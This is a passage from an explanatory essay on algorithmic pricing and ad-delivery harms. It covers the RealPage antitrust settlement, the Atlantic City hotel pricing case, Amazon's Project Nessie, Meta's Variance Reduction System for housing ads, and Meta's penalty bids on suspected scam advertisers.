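| Range of rents | Hard floor, soft ceiling | Equal leeway in both directions, at a percentage the landlord sets |
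| Automatic acceptance | Pressure to turn it on | Each landlord chooses its own settings |
| Meetings | Landlords discuss strategy and private data | RealPage may not host or join such discussions |

In the earlier example, a landlord who lets recommendations go 5% above the $2,000 ceiling must also let them go 5% below the $1,500 floor, to $1,425. The new rule removes a built-in bias towards higher rents, though it does not require lower ones.

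As an exception, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area if a building lacks two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024, but it may not conduct new ones.

A monitor chosen by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance with the settlement for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The Justice Department can inspect the code. The settlement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

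Critics disagree about whether these terms go too far or not far enough. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, asked how much competitor data landlords may still enter and how the terms would stop RealPage from coordinating prices. The settlement bars RealPage from using competitors' private data that a landlord has entered, but many landlords will still use the same models, which may react to the market in similar ways.

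The training rules also don't fully prevent software from learning to price for the group. RealPage is not allowed to train most of its models on private rents, but one of the two renewal models may still learn from other landlords' old renewal offers. Year-old data reveals little about a competitor's current plans, but a model can still learn from it how tenants respond when many landlords raise rents together.

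Doane and colleagues have the opposite concern, that the limits will stop landlords from competing harder when rivals have empty apartments. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, a law firm's advice to landlords, calls the federal case "much ado about nothing". RealPage said the settlement formalized changes it had "already made or planned". The department received eight public comments and still supported the deal (2026). The judge's approval is not strong evidence that the terms will work, because the legal test is only whether a settlement is within the range of the public interest, not whether it is the best available.

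Landlords have settled separately. Greystar agreed to pay $50 million to tenants in a class action and $7 million to nine states. The Justice Department's settlement with another landlord, Cortland, announced in January 2025, is stricter about data than RealPage's. It bars Cortland from using competitors' sensitive data "to train or run any pricing model", with no exception for old data, and requires a monitor if Cortland uses outside pricing software. A judge entered a final judgment against LivCor around the start of July 2026, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026). The department filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge (2026) that month. Another proposed settlement covers Pinnacle.

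Some states and cities have gone further. California and New York passed laws against certain uses of rent-setting software in 2025, and RealPage is challenging New York's on constitutional grounds. Philadelphia lets tenants claim three times their losses or $2,000 per violation (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws*). Berkeley paused its ban after RealPage sued.

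No one knows yet whether these changes have lowered rents. The published estimates stop in 2019 or 2023, before the settlement. A good test would compare rents at RealPage's clients' buildings with those at similar buildings, before and after the changes, but the company says it made some changes early, so the starting date is unclear. The monitor's annual reports will cover compliance with the terms, not rents. RealPage could therefore comply with every term while its clients' rents stayed as high as before, a risk with any remedy that regulators judge by a narrow measure.

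### Hotels that share a pricing program

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, requires an agreement, so it may not cover independent programs that learn to keep prices high. When companies share a software supplier, prosecutors and customers can point to an arrangement that is closer to an agreement. A recent case about hotel rooms in Atlantic City addresses how close that arrangement has to be.

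The hotels used Rainmaker, a program now owned by the software company Cendyn. The Rainmaker Group had also owned LRO before RealPage bought it. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), guests allege that the casino-hotels continuously sent Rainmaker their private price and occupancy data, and that it used the combined data to recommend a rate to each hotel. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations. They could override a recommendation, but Cendyn allegedly told them to do so only in extreme circumstances and scored them on how often they did.

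Lawyers call this kind of arrangement a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*. The supplier is the hub and the competitors are the spokes. It counts as price fixing among the competitors only if they also have an agreement with one another, called the rim. A lower court dismissed the case for lack of such an agreement. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years, they kept the final say over prices, and in the court's view the guests had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the data.

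On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. Guests without direct proof of an agreement must show that the hotels behaved alike and that other facts point to coordination. As evidence that the hotels behaved alike, the guests cited rising room rates alongside falling occupancy. In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. One defendant, Hard Rock, did not fit the pattern, since its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

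For the second part, the court relied heavily on the economics of casinos. An empty room costs a casino-hotel more than it costs an ordinary hotel, because guests also gamble. A casino-hotel acting alone should therefore cut its rates when rooms are empty, unless it expects its rivals to keep theirs high. The judges wrote that they could think of "no other explanation" than collusion. That seems too strong. Official reports cited in the opinion show that casinos' share of industry revenue fell from about 72% in 2017 to 55% in 2019. Room revenue may have become more important to the hotels, although higher room rates would account for some of the shift.

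The ruling lets the case proceed but does not find that anyone fixed prices. At this stage the court had to accept the guests' allegations as true, and it said it was not deciding how the software works. It also rejected the lower court's demand for more technical detail, because the guests could not examine Cendyn's program before the parties exchanged evidence.

*Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the Third Circuit as the first federal appeals court to let algorithmic price-fixing claims survive a motion to dismiss. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Cendyn and hotels in Las Vegas. But A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels* notes that the guests who sued in Las Vegas did not dispute on appeal that Cendyn's software kept the hotels' data separate.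 The two decisions may therefore reflect differences in the facts alleged more than disagreement about the law.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that supported the Atlantic City hotels, had asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formula. The court answered that the guests had gone much further by alleging an exchange of private data and confidence that no competitor would undercut the resulting prices. A supplier that used only each client's own data and public prices would be harder to sue. Its clients might still end up charging high prices, as programs in the simulations did without any private data.

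### Amazon's Nessie

Amazon allegedly raised prices without sharing a software supplier with its competitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, mainly over its treatment of sellers and rival stores. Part of their complaint concerns a pricing program called Project Nessie. Many online shops automatically match Amazon's prices. The FTC alleges that Nessie predicted for which products competitors would match a price increase, raised Amazon's prices on those products, and kept them high once competitors had followed.

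Suppose Amazon and a competitor both sell a kettle for $20, and the competitor's software copies Amazon's price. If Amazon moves to $22, the competitor does too, and shoppers have no cheaper option. Amazon can do this without an agreement or private data if it can guess well how the competitor's software will respond.

The FTC alleges that Amazon used Nessie to take more than $1 billion from American households. In April 2018 alone, Nessie allegedly set the prices of more than eight million items that customers bought, for a total of nearly $194 million. The $194 million is the full amount customers paid, not the overcharge.

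According to the complaint, Amazon switched Nessie off during its Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when the press and shoppers were paying more attention, and then switched it back on. If so, managers probably knew that customers would object. The pauses alone do not prove that Amazon was hiding anything, since it might have wanted lower prices when shoppers compare them most. Amazon stopped using the program in 2019, but the FTC alleges that in 2022 an executive suggested reviving it to increase profits.

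Amazon says Nessie was instead meant to keep its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. It says the program ran on a subset of products for a few years, did not work as intended, and was scrapped. The fly-book sellers show that automatic pricing rules can have absurd results, and two shops that keep undercutting each other could drive a price below cost. Internal records of Nessie's price changes could help show whether it only corrected such cases.

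The FTC challenges Nessie as an "unfair method of competition" under the FTC Act, which does not require an agreement between competitors. In September 2024 a federal judge in Seattle allowed the agency's claims to proceed and later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

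## Meta's delivery of housing and job ads

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can deliver job ads to a skewed audience without anyone planning it. An employer can open an ad to every adult in the country and still get an audience that is 90% male, because Meta's software selects the people in that group who seem most likely to click at the lowest price. For job and housing ads, such a skew may violate American civil-rights law. In 2023, Meta changed how it delivers housing ads because of a federal lawsuit. The change seems to have made audiences more balanced but smaller for the same money.

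### How the auction picks an audience

Whenever Meta has room to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose advertisers included that user in their audience. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

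The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score estimates how good the ad's text and pictures are. The ad with the highest total value wins. Most advertisers set a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each user. Advertisers don't see these bids.

Suppose an employer targets a job ad at equal numbers of men and women. The software bids $1 a click, predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click, and adds a quality score of 0.2 cents. The ad is worth 2.2 cents in an auction for a man and 1.7 cents in one for a woman. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything between 1 and 3 cents, the job ad wins 60% of the auctions for men and 35% of those for women, so about 63% of its views go to men.

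Women may also cost more to reach because other advertisers bid more for them. Suppose men and women are equally likely to click, but the best rival ad in an auction for a woman is worth between 1.4 and 3.4 cents. The job ad then wins 40% of the auctions for women. Higher rival bids and a difference in click rates together have a much stronger effect than either alone.

| | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Men's share of views |
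|---|---|---|---|
| Women less likely to click | 60% | 35% | 63% |
| Women cost more to reach | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 15% | 80% |

A bigger budget lets the software bid more. If it bids $1.50 a click and men and women click at the same rate, showing the ad once is worth 3.2 cents. The ad then wins every auction for a man and 90% of those for a woman, and men's share of the times it is shown falls to 53%.

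The formula doesn't include gender, but an ad can end up with a male audience even if neither the employer nor Meta wants one. This harms women who would have applied but never saw the ad, and the total value doesn't include their loss.

### Experiments with real ads

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found an early sign of the price effect in a field test of ads about careers in science and technology. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports that Facebook consistently showed these ads to more men than women, even though it had more female users and the women who saw the ads clicked more often. A lack of interest among women therefore couldn't explain the result. Lambrecht and Tucker suspected that women's readiness to click made them more expensive to reach, so the career ads lost more of the auctions for women.

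Ali and colleagues tested this idea by running the same ad for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached with very low budgets and under 45% with high budgets. When the audience was everyone in the United States, the correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88. An advertiser with a small budget can therefore reach fewer women than men without excluding women from the target audience.

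The content of an ad had a larger effect. With the same budget and no targeting by gender, an ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and an ad about cosmetics reached one that was more than 90% female. The pictures caused most of this difference. Ali and colleagues swapped them after six and a half hours, and within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed. Men and women clicked about as often as before, so their reactions are very unlikely to have caused the change.

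Another test ruled out viewers' reactions as the cause more directly. Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently. When the ads were open to all American users, the audience was 58% male for the "male" pictures and 44% male for the "female" ones. Facebook's software had evidently classified the pictures automatically and predicted who would be interested.

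Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. Facebook reports the gender and location of an ad's audience but not its race, so the researchers built an audience from North Carolina's public voter records, with white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another. This let them infer race from location, except for the roughly one-tenth of views that came from outside these areas.

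In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier job ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black. All the job ads ran at the same time, had the same budget and targeted the same people. They faced the same competition, so the differences must have come from how Facebook's software treated their content.

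The audiences for housing ads varied less, from 51% to 72% Black depending on the kind of property. A generic ad that linked to Google had an audience near the top of that range, so the unusual housing ads were the ones that reached more white users.

Ali and colleagues spent a little over $8,500 on their own ads and can't say how typical the results are. Facebook's predictions might also have been right. If men are more likely to click on an ad for lumber jobs, the software was working as designed when it skewed delivery toward them. But the people who weren't shown the ad had no chance to indicate whether they were interested.

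In 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of housing discrimination. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's ad delivery system played any part. Soon afterwards, experiments by Ali and colleagues provided evidence that it did.

### From advertisers' choices to Meta's own

Until then, most complaints had been about advertisers. In 2016, ProPublica's reporters bought housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". To settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers in 2019 from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. For these ads, it also replaced a tool that finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. Cormican (2022), writing for Meta in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, explains that the replacement was called Special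 Ad Audiences.

These measures did not stop the auction from selecting among the people an advertiser had included. Demographic bias also persisted in the replacement tool, according to Imana and colleagues, who cite a 2022 audit by Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues. Removing a user's gender or race from a program's data does little to reduce such bias if other data, such as the pages a person likes, carry much the same information.

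The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. It accused Meta of two kinds of discrimination in housing ads. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. *Disparate impact* means that a practice affects groups differently, whether or not anyone intended it to, so this charge fits the auction well.

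Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed. The sum is trivial for a company of Meta's size, and the changes to its software mattered more. According to the Justice Department's web page on the case, Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build a new system to reduce disparities in who sees them. Meta volunteered to use the new system for job and credit ads too.

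Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that removing the bias had always been "a question of will," not feasibility. The dates give his claim some support, since Facebook had known of the experiments since 2019 but announced the new delivery system only three years later, as part of a settlement. If he is right, managers accepted a known harm. But Facebook had publicly disputed that its system discriminated, and without internal documents it is hard to know whether its managers believed the denial.

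### The Variance Reduction System

Meta announced its plan for the new system, called the Variance Reduction System (VRS), as part of the settlement and had built it by January 2023. Meta wrote in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that the system is meant to help "advance the equitable distribution of ads". The VRS compares the people who see an ad with its *eligible audience*, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days.

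The comparison counts *impressions*, or times an ad appeared on a screen, rather than people. Suppose a housing ad is open to 1,000 men and 1,000 women. If the women saw 60,000 ads of all kinds in the past month and the men saw 40,000, the benchmark is 60% women. People who use Facebook more therefore count for more. If women then get only 40% of the housing ad's impressions, the gap is

½ × (|0.60 − 0.40| + |0.40 − 0.60|) = 0.20

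The settlement calls this gap the *variance*. It is the share of impressions, here 20%, that would have to move from one group to another to match the benchmark. The formula halves the sum because each moved impression changes two groups' shares. The variance by race uses the same formula with four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

Users report their own sex, but Meta has to estimate their race. Meta uses a standard method that combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of the area where they live, and assigns a race if its probability is at least 50%. It also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them.

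While a housing ad runs, VRS periodically measures the gap and changes the bids. A program trained on past ads receives the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad, but not that person's sex or race. It raises or lowers a multiplier on the advertiser's bid, whichever is more likely to narrow the gap. Meta has also used auction prices for other purposes, such as charging suspected scammers more.

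The gap can close in two ways. In the first row of the table above, the job ad wins 60% of auctions for men and 35% for women. Raising the bid for women by a third makes the ad worth 2.2 cents for both groups, and it wins 60% of all auctions. Cutting the bid for men by a quarter makes it worth 1.7 cents for both groups, and it wins 35%. Either change closes the gap, but with the second, fewer men see the ad and no more women do.

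The agreed targets are for *coverage*, the share of housing ads whose gap stays within a limit. Meta reports its results every four months to Guidehouse, a consulting firm that acts as outside reviewer. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024.

| Largest gap allowed | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
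|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

No system could keep every small ad within the 5% limit. If each of 300 impressions were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5% about 7% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, this would almost never happen. Chance therefore explains little of the shortfall among larger ads, almost a third of which exceeded the 5% limit for race.

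Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's on all eight targets, but both used the totals that Meta had compiled for each ad, so Guidehouse's are not an independent measurement. Guidehouse had no records of individual users for the period and tested Meta's method on artificial data that it created. It found that the results depend on the 50% threshold for assigning a race, but judged the threshold reasonable because it is common practice. Some impressions were missing from the count, such as those of users whose sex was unknown. Guidehouse calculated that the problems it found in Meta's data were too small to have turned a failure into a pass.

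Imana and colleagues point out that Meta proposed the reviewer, Guidehouse, and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse also gets no information about costs and runs no test ads. Readers can't tell from coverage figures alone how many ads would have met the targets without VRS.

### A test from outside

Imana and colleagues measured this by placing ads as ordinary advertisers. Anyone who places a housing ad on Meta must label it as one, and the label switches on VRS. They ran identical ads in pairs, one with the label and one without. Leaving the label off a real housing ad could have got them barred from advertising, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two education programmes, insurance and a financial service. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and its audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and gender.

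Testing six ads for two characteristics, race and gender, with three repetitions gave 36 pairs. The gap by race was above 10% in all 18 race pairs without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gap by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS, so there was much less to correct.

Outsiders can't see Meta's benchmark, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS. This favours VRS, because it assumes that VRS matches the benchmark on average. But the estimate of 42% Black and 58% white is close to the 43% and 57% among the listed voters whom Meta could match to an account, so the narrowing by race was probably real.

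For the same budget, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Meta doesn't tell advertisers about the adjustments or what they cost. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the ads in a pair went to different lists of people, and advertisers may have competed more for one list than the other. The housing label might also trigger changes other than VRS, in which case the figures would include their effects too.

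Imana and colleagues compared how many people in each group saw the hair product ad, which Meta mostly showed to Black women. In four of six comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw it. Researchers call this *levelling down*, meaning that a disparity shrinks because the better-served group loses rather than because the other group gains. This is consistent with prediction 4, that a remedy judged by a narrow measure moves the harm to outcomes the measure doesn't cover.

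### What the settlement leaves out

The terms count impressions, which are a poor measure of how many people see an ad. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that Meta shows once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Measured against an even split between men and women, the ad's gap is zero. This is an extreme case, and ad platforms try not to show people the same ad too often, but the terms don't rule out milder versions. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide from the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that regulators should instead measure the number of people reached.

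Coverage also gives an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could in theory meet its targets by adjusting small ads and not large ones. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues looked at nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81% target for race lets Meta miss the limit on 19% of ads. If those were the largest ads in the sample, they would account for 79% of its impressions.

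There is no evidence that Meta has neglected larger ads. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was a little higher for ads with over 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300, the opposite of what such neglect would produce. But ads with a million impressions are so rare that they would barely affect the figure for ads over 1,000. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for small and large ads.

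Meta's voluntary use of VRS on job and credit ads seems to have achieved much less. Imana and colleagues ran the hair ad again with those labels:

| Label on the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The gap stayed above 10% for the job and credit labels. This test used a single ad with three audiences, so it can't show how Meta treats job ads in general. But Meta says it uses the same system for all three categories, and the gap closed only in the category with a legal target. This gives some support to prediction 3, that a voluntary policy will reduce harm less than a change that makes the harm count. Meta had already built the tool, and the court-backed target probably determined how hard the company used it.

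The settlement did not cover education ads. In an earlier audit, Imana and two colleagues found evidence of racial bias in how Meta delivered these ads, and they concluded that it might break anti-discrimination law. The 2025 test included two of the ads from that audit. Both had a gap by race of more than 10% in every repetition without VRS, and of less than 10% in every repetition with the housing label. Meta could therefore probably reduce the skew in education ads by extending VRS to them.

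Ebadolahi lists further omissions, such as ads for health care. VRS also doesn't address discrimination by disability or national origin, or against people with a particular combination of characteristics. For instance, an ad that reached only white women and Black men could pass the separate tests for race and sex.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler way to get a balanced audience. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons using the same six ads, the four campaigns together reached more people in each group and cost less per person.

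With a separate budget for each group, competition for one group doesn't reduce spending on another. In the earlier example, the auction spends less on women because their clicks are less likely or more expensive. If the advertiser sets aside $10 for women, the software has to spend it on the women who are cheapest to reach and can't shift it to men. Advertisers can also see how much they are spending on each group, which they can't see under VRS.

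Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, however, because some groups cost more to reach. Imana and colleagues report the gains in reach and cost but no figures for the gap, so it is unclear whether this method would meet the settlement's targets. They also knew each voter's race from public records. Most advertisers don't have this information, so Meta would have to estimate race and divide the budget on their behalf. That might lead to a different legal challenge, because Meta would be openly sorting people by race to decide how much to spend advertising to them.

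The split budget is evidence that the higher cost under VRS comes from Meta's design and that fairness doesn't require it, but Imana and colleagues don't present it as a finished solution. They also raise the option of requiring that VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions. Meta could also change how it sets prices for these ads and bear some of the cost itself.

### After June 2026

When Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the targets in January 2023, the department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Neither side appears to have announced what happened to VRS after that date. The department's case page lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* was still dated January 2025 a year later.

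Meta has kept its special rules for advertisers. Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026), which describes software tools released a month after the term ended, includes requirements specific to housing, employment and financial ads. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, found that only two sentences in Meta's guidance on such ads changed between 28 June and 1 August, and only slightly. But these rules govern what advertisers may choose, and Meta could keep them all while weakening VRS or switching it off.

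New federal pressure over skewed ad delivery looks unlikely for now. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The order still allows claims of disparate treatment, but those are harder to bring against an auction whose formula doesn't include race or gender.

Researchers can still check the system without Meta's cooperation by running pairs of ads, which cost $40 per pair in the test by Imana and colleagues. If the housing label no longer narrows the racial gap, Meta has probably stopped using VRS or weakened it.

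## Meta's handling of scam ads

Meta adjusts auction prices for advertisers it suspects of fraud, as it does to balance the audiences of housing ads. A probable scammer can often keep advertising but has to pay more. People at Meta wrote this rule and discussed its cost in internal documents that Reuters reporters later reviewed. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects their stories from November and December 2025. Meta says the documents give a distorted picture of its work against fraud.

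### A ban at 95% certainty

Before an auction, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Since 2024, it has charged higher prices, which it calls *penalty bids*, to advertisers who fall below that threshold but still seem likely to be scammers.

Suppose the software gives 1,000 advertisers a 90% probability of fraud, and its estimates are accurate. Meta bans none of them because they fall below its 95% threshold, although 900 are scammers. A wrongful ban can ruin an honest business, and a missed scammer can take someone's savings, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. A threshold of 95% is right if banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as leaving 19 scammers in place. If penalty bids make the remaining scammers less harmful, they justify a higher threshold.

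Meta also tolerated more from advertisers who spent more. It did not block a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud until it had flagged the advertiser at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" kept their access after more than 500 strikes. Large accounts collect more mistaken strikes because they run more ads, but a company protecting its revenue would also treat them more leniently.

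Meta charged Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, higher ad prices instead of banning it. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta says it later cut ties with the company. Reuters found that the company's listed headquarters address did not exist.

### When a penalty removes a scam ad

The Reuters stories don't give the size of the penalty, so these figures are hypothetical. Suppose a scammer will pay up to 3 cents to show an ad once, one honest advertiser wants the same space, and the winner pays just enough to beat the loser. With a 25% penalty, the scammer has to bid 25% more than the honest advertiser to win.

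If the honest advertiser bids 2 cents, the scammer wins with or without the penalty. The penalty raises the price from 2 cents to 2.5, so the user sees the same scam and Meta earns more from it. If the honest advertiser bids 2.6 cents, the scammer would have to pay 3.25 cents to win, so the scammer drops out. This penalty removes the scam ad only when the honest bid is between 2.4 and 3 cents.

The table shows the results for 1,000 auctions if the honest bid is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3 cents.

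| Penalty | Auctions the scammer wins | Income from scam ads | Income from honest ads | Meta's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $20.00 | $0.00 | $20.00 |
| 25% | 70% | $14.88 | $7.20 | $22.08 |
| 100% | 25% | $6.25 | $11.25 | $17.50 |

A modest penalty removes some scam ads and raises Meta's total income, while a large one removes most scam ads but lowers that income. If Meta cared only about income in this example, it would choose a penalty of about 26%, and the scammer would still win 69% of the auctions. In *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, Uren (2025) calls the policy "a two-sided incentive" because it discourages scammers from buying ads but encourages Meta to accept them.

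Penalty bids also leave the most profitable scams running, since a scammer who takes more from each victim can pay more for each click. Santa Clara County in California, which sued Meta in May 2026, accuses the company of deliberately keeping scams that exceed a certain profit margin, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘A battle worth fighting’* (2026).

The county's *Initial Complaint (Meta Scam Advertisements)* (2026) argues that competition from scammers also costs legitimate businesses money by raising the prices they pay for ads. In the example, an honest advertiser bidding 3.2 cents pays 3 cents to beat the scammer. A 25% penalty would cut that price to 2.4 cents, so penalty bids should reduce this particular harm.

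The only public evidence of how well Meta's penalties worked comes from Meta itself. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total ad revenue, but he gave no figures. The lower revenue is some evidence that Meta did not design the penalties simply to earn more from fraud.

### More scams for people who click

According to the documents, users who click on a scam ad are likely to see more scam ads. Meta's software treats the click as a sign of interest and raises its estimate of how likely the user is to click on similar ads.

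Because the auction multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of a click, a past click can cancel out a penalty. Suppose a scammer bids $2 a click and the software predicts a 1% chance of a click, which makes the ad worth 2 cents. If an honest ad is also worth 2 cents, the scam ad loses, because with a 25% penalty it must be worth 2.5 cents to match. But if the user has clicked on a similar ad before and the prediction rises to 1.5%, the scam ad is worth 3 cents and wins. The penalty then keeps the scam from people who would probably have ignored it, but not from those most likely to fall for it.

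Meta's software can direct scam ads to vulnerable people without anyone intending it, because it predicts clicks and its objective doesn't include what users lose afterwards. But in a lawsuit filed in October 2026, Rhode Island's attorney general alleges that Meta "knowingly and intentionally" used its data to help advertisers reach vulnerable people (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*).

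Meta's software can also make a scam more persuasive. In November 2025, Horwitz tested Meta's defences with ads that offered a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ tool suggested ten new versions, including one beginning "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It also offered to test all the versions and spend more on the best performers. Horwitz declined, but the original ads still reached more than 20,000 users.

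### What Meta expected to earn

Meta's staff made several estimates of the problem for internal use.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 billion ads shown per day | December 2024 | "Higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud |
| About $7 billion a year | Late 2024 | Revenue from those ads |
| $3.5 billion every six months | November 2024 | Scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure |
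| 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion | Late 2024 | Projected revenue from scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods |

The last figure includes other banned advertising as well as scams, though people often quote it as Meta's income from scams alone. The $7 billion is about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

The company limited how much its safety staff could reduce this income. It set a *revenue guardrail*, an internal cap on how much revenue a safety measure may cost. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The cap also covered honest ads that the team blocked by mistake, and the manager in charge urged caution.

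Uren argues that giving up $135 million does little about a $16 billion problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the $16 billion covers a full year rather than six months, and another ad replaces each one Meta blocks. If replacement ads brought in 90% as much money, the team could have removed $1.35 billion of scam ads in six months without exceeding the cap. It is unclear whether Meta counted this replacement income. Even $1.35 billion is well below the $3.5 billion Meta expected to earn in that time from the ads with higher legal risk.

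Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads. According to the November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". In the unethical optimization principle, the program goes wrong because it ignores the expected penalty C, but people at Meta had estimated the penalty and found it smaller than the gain.

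After a meeting with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in October 2024, Meta executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

### Meta's reply

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had made it to justify planned safety spending, which then went ahead. He also said a later calculation produced a lower figure, but he declined to give it. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Meta told the newsletter fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue. That statement allows for a share just under 10%, and it could be true even if the original estimate were correct, because the estimate included more than fraud.

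Stone also said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to. He said the company fights scams "aggressively" because users, legitimate advertisers and Meta itself don't want them. According to Stone, Meta had substantially expanded the staff working on scam ads, and it tells investors that its efforts against illicit ads reduce revenue.

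As evidence of progress, Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads by that point in 2025. According to *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026), Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in the full year, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

Reports of scam ads could fall because there are fewer scams or because users have given up on reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages a week. Users who get no response to those reports may not bother to report scam ads either. The number of removed ads is also a poor measure of success, because it rises when scammers submit more ads.

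### Who made the decision

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, lists the case in its database of AI incidents as *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025). The software applied a threshold that people had chosen, although the title suggests a technical failure. Any gaming of the system was done by the scammers. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired in 2024, described an industry of specialists in China who exploit weaknesses in Meta's enforcement.

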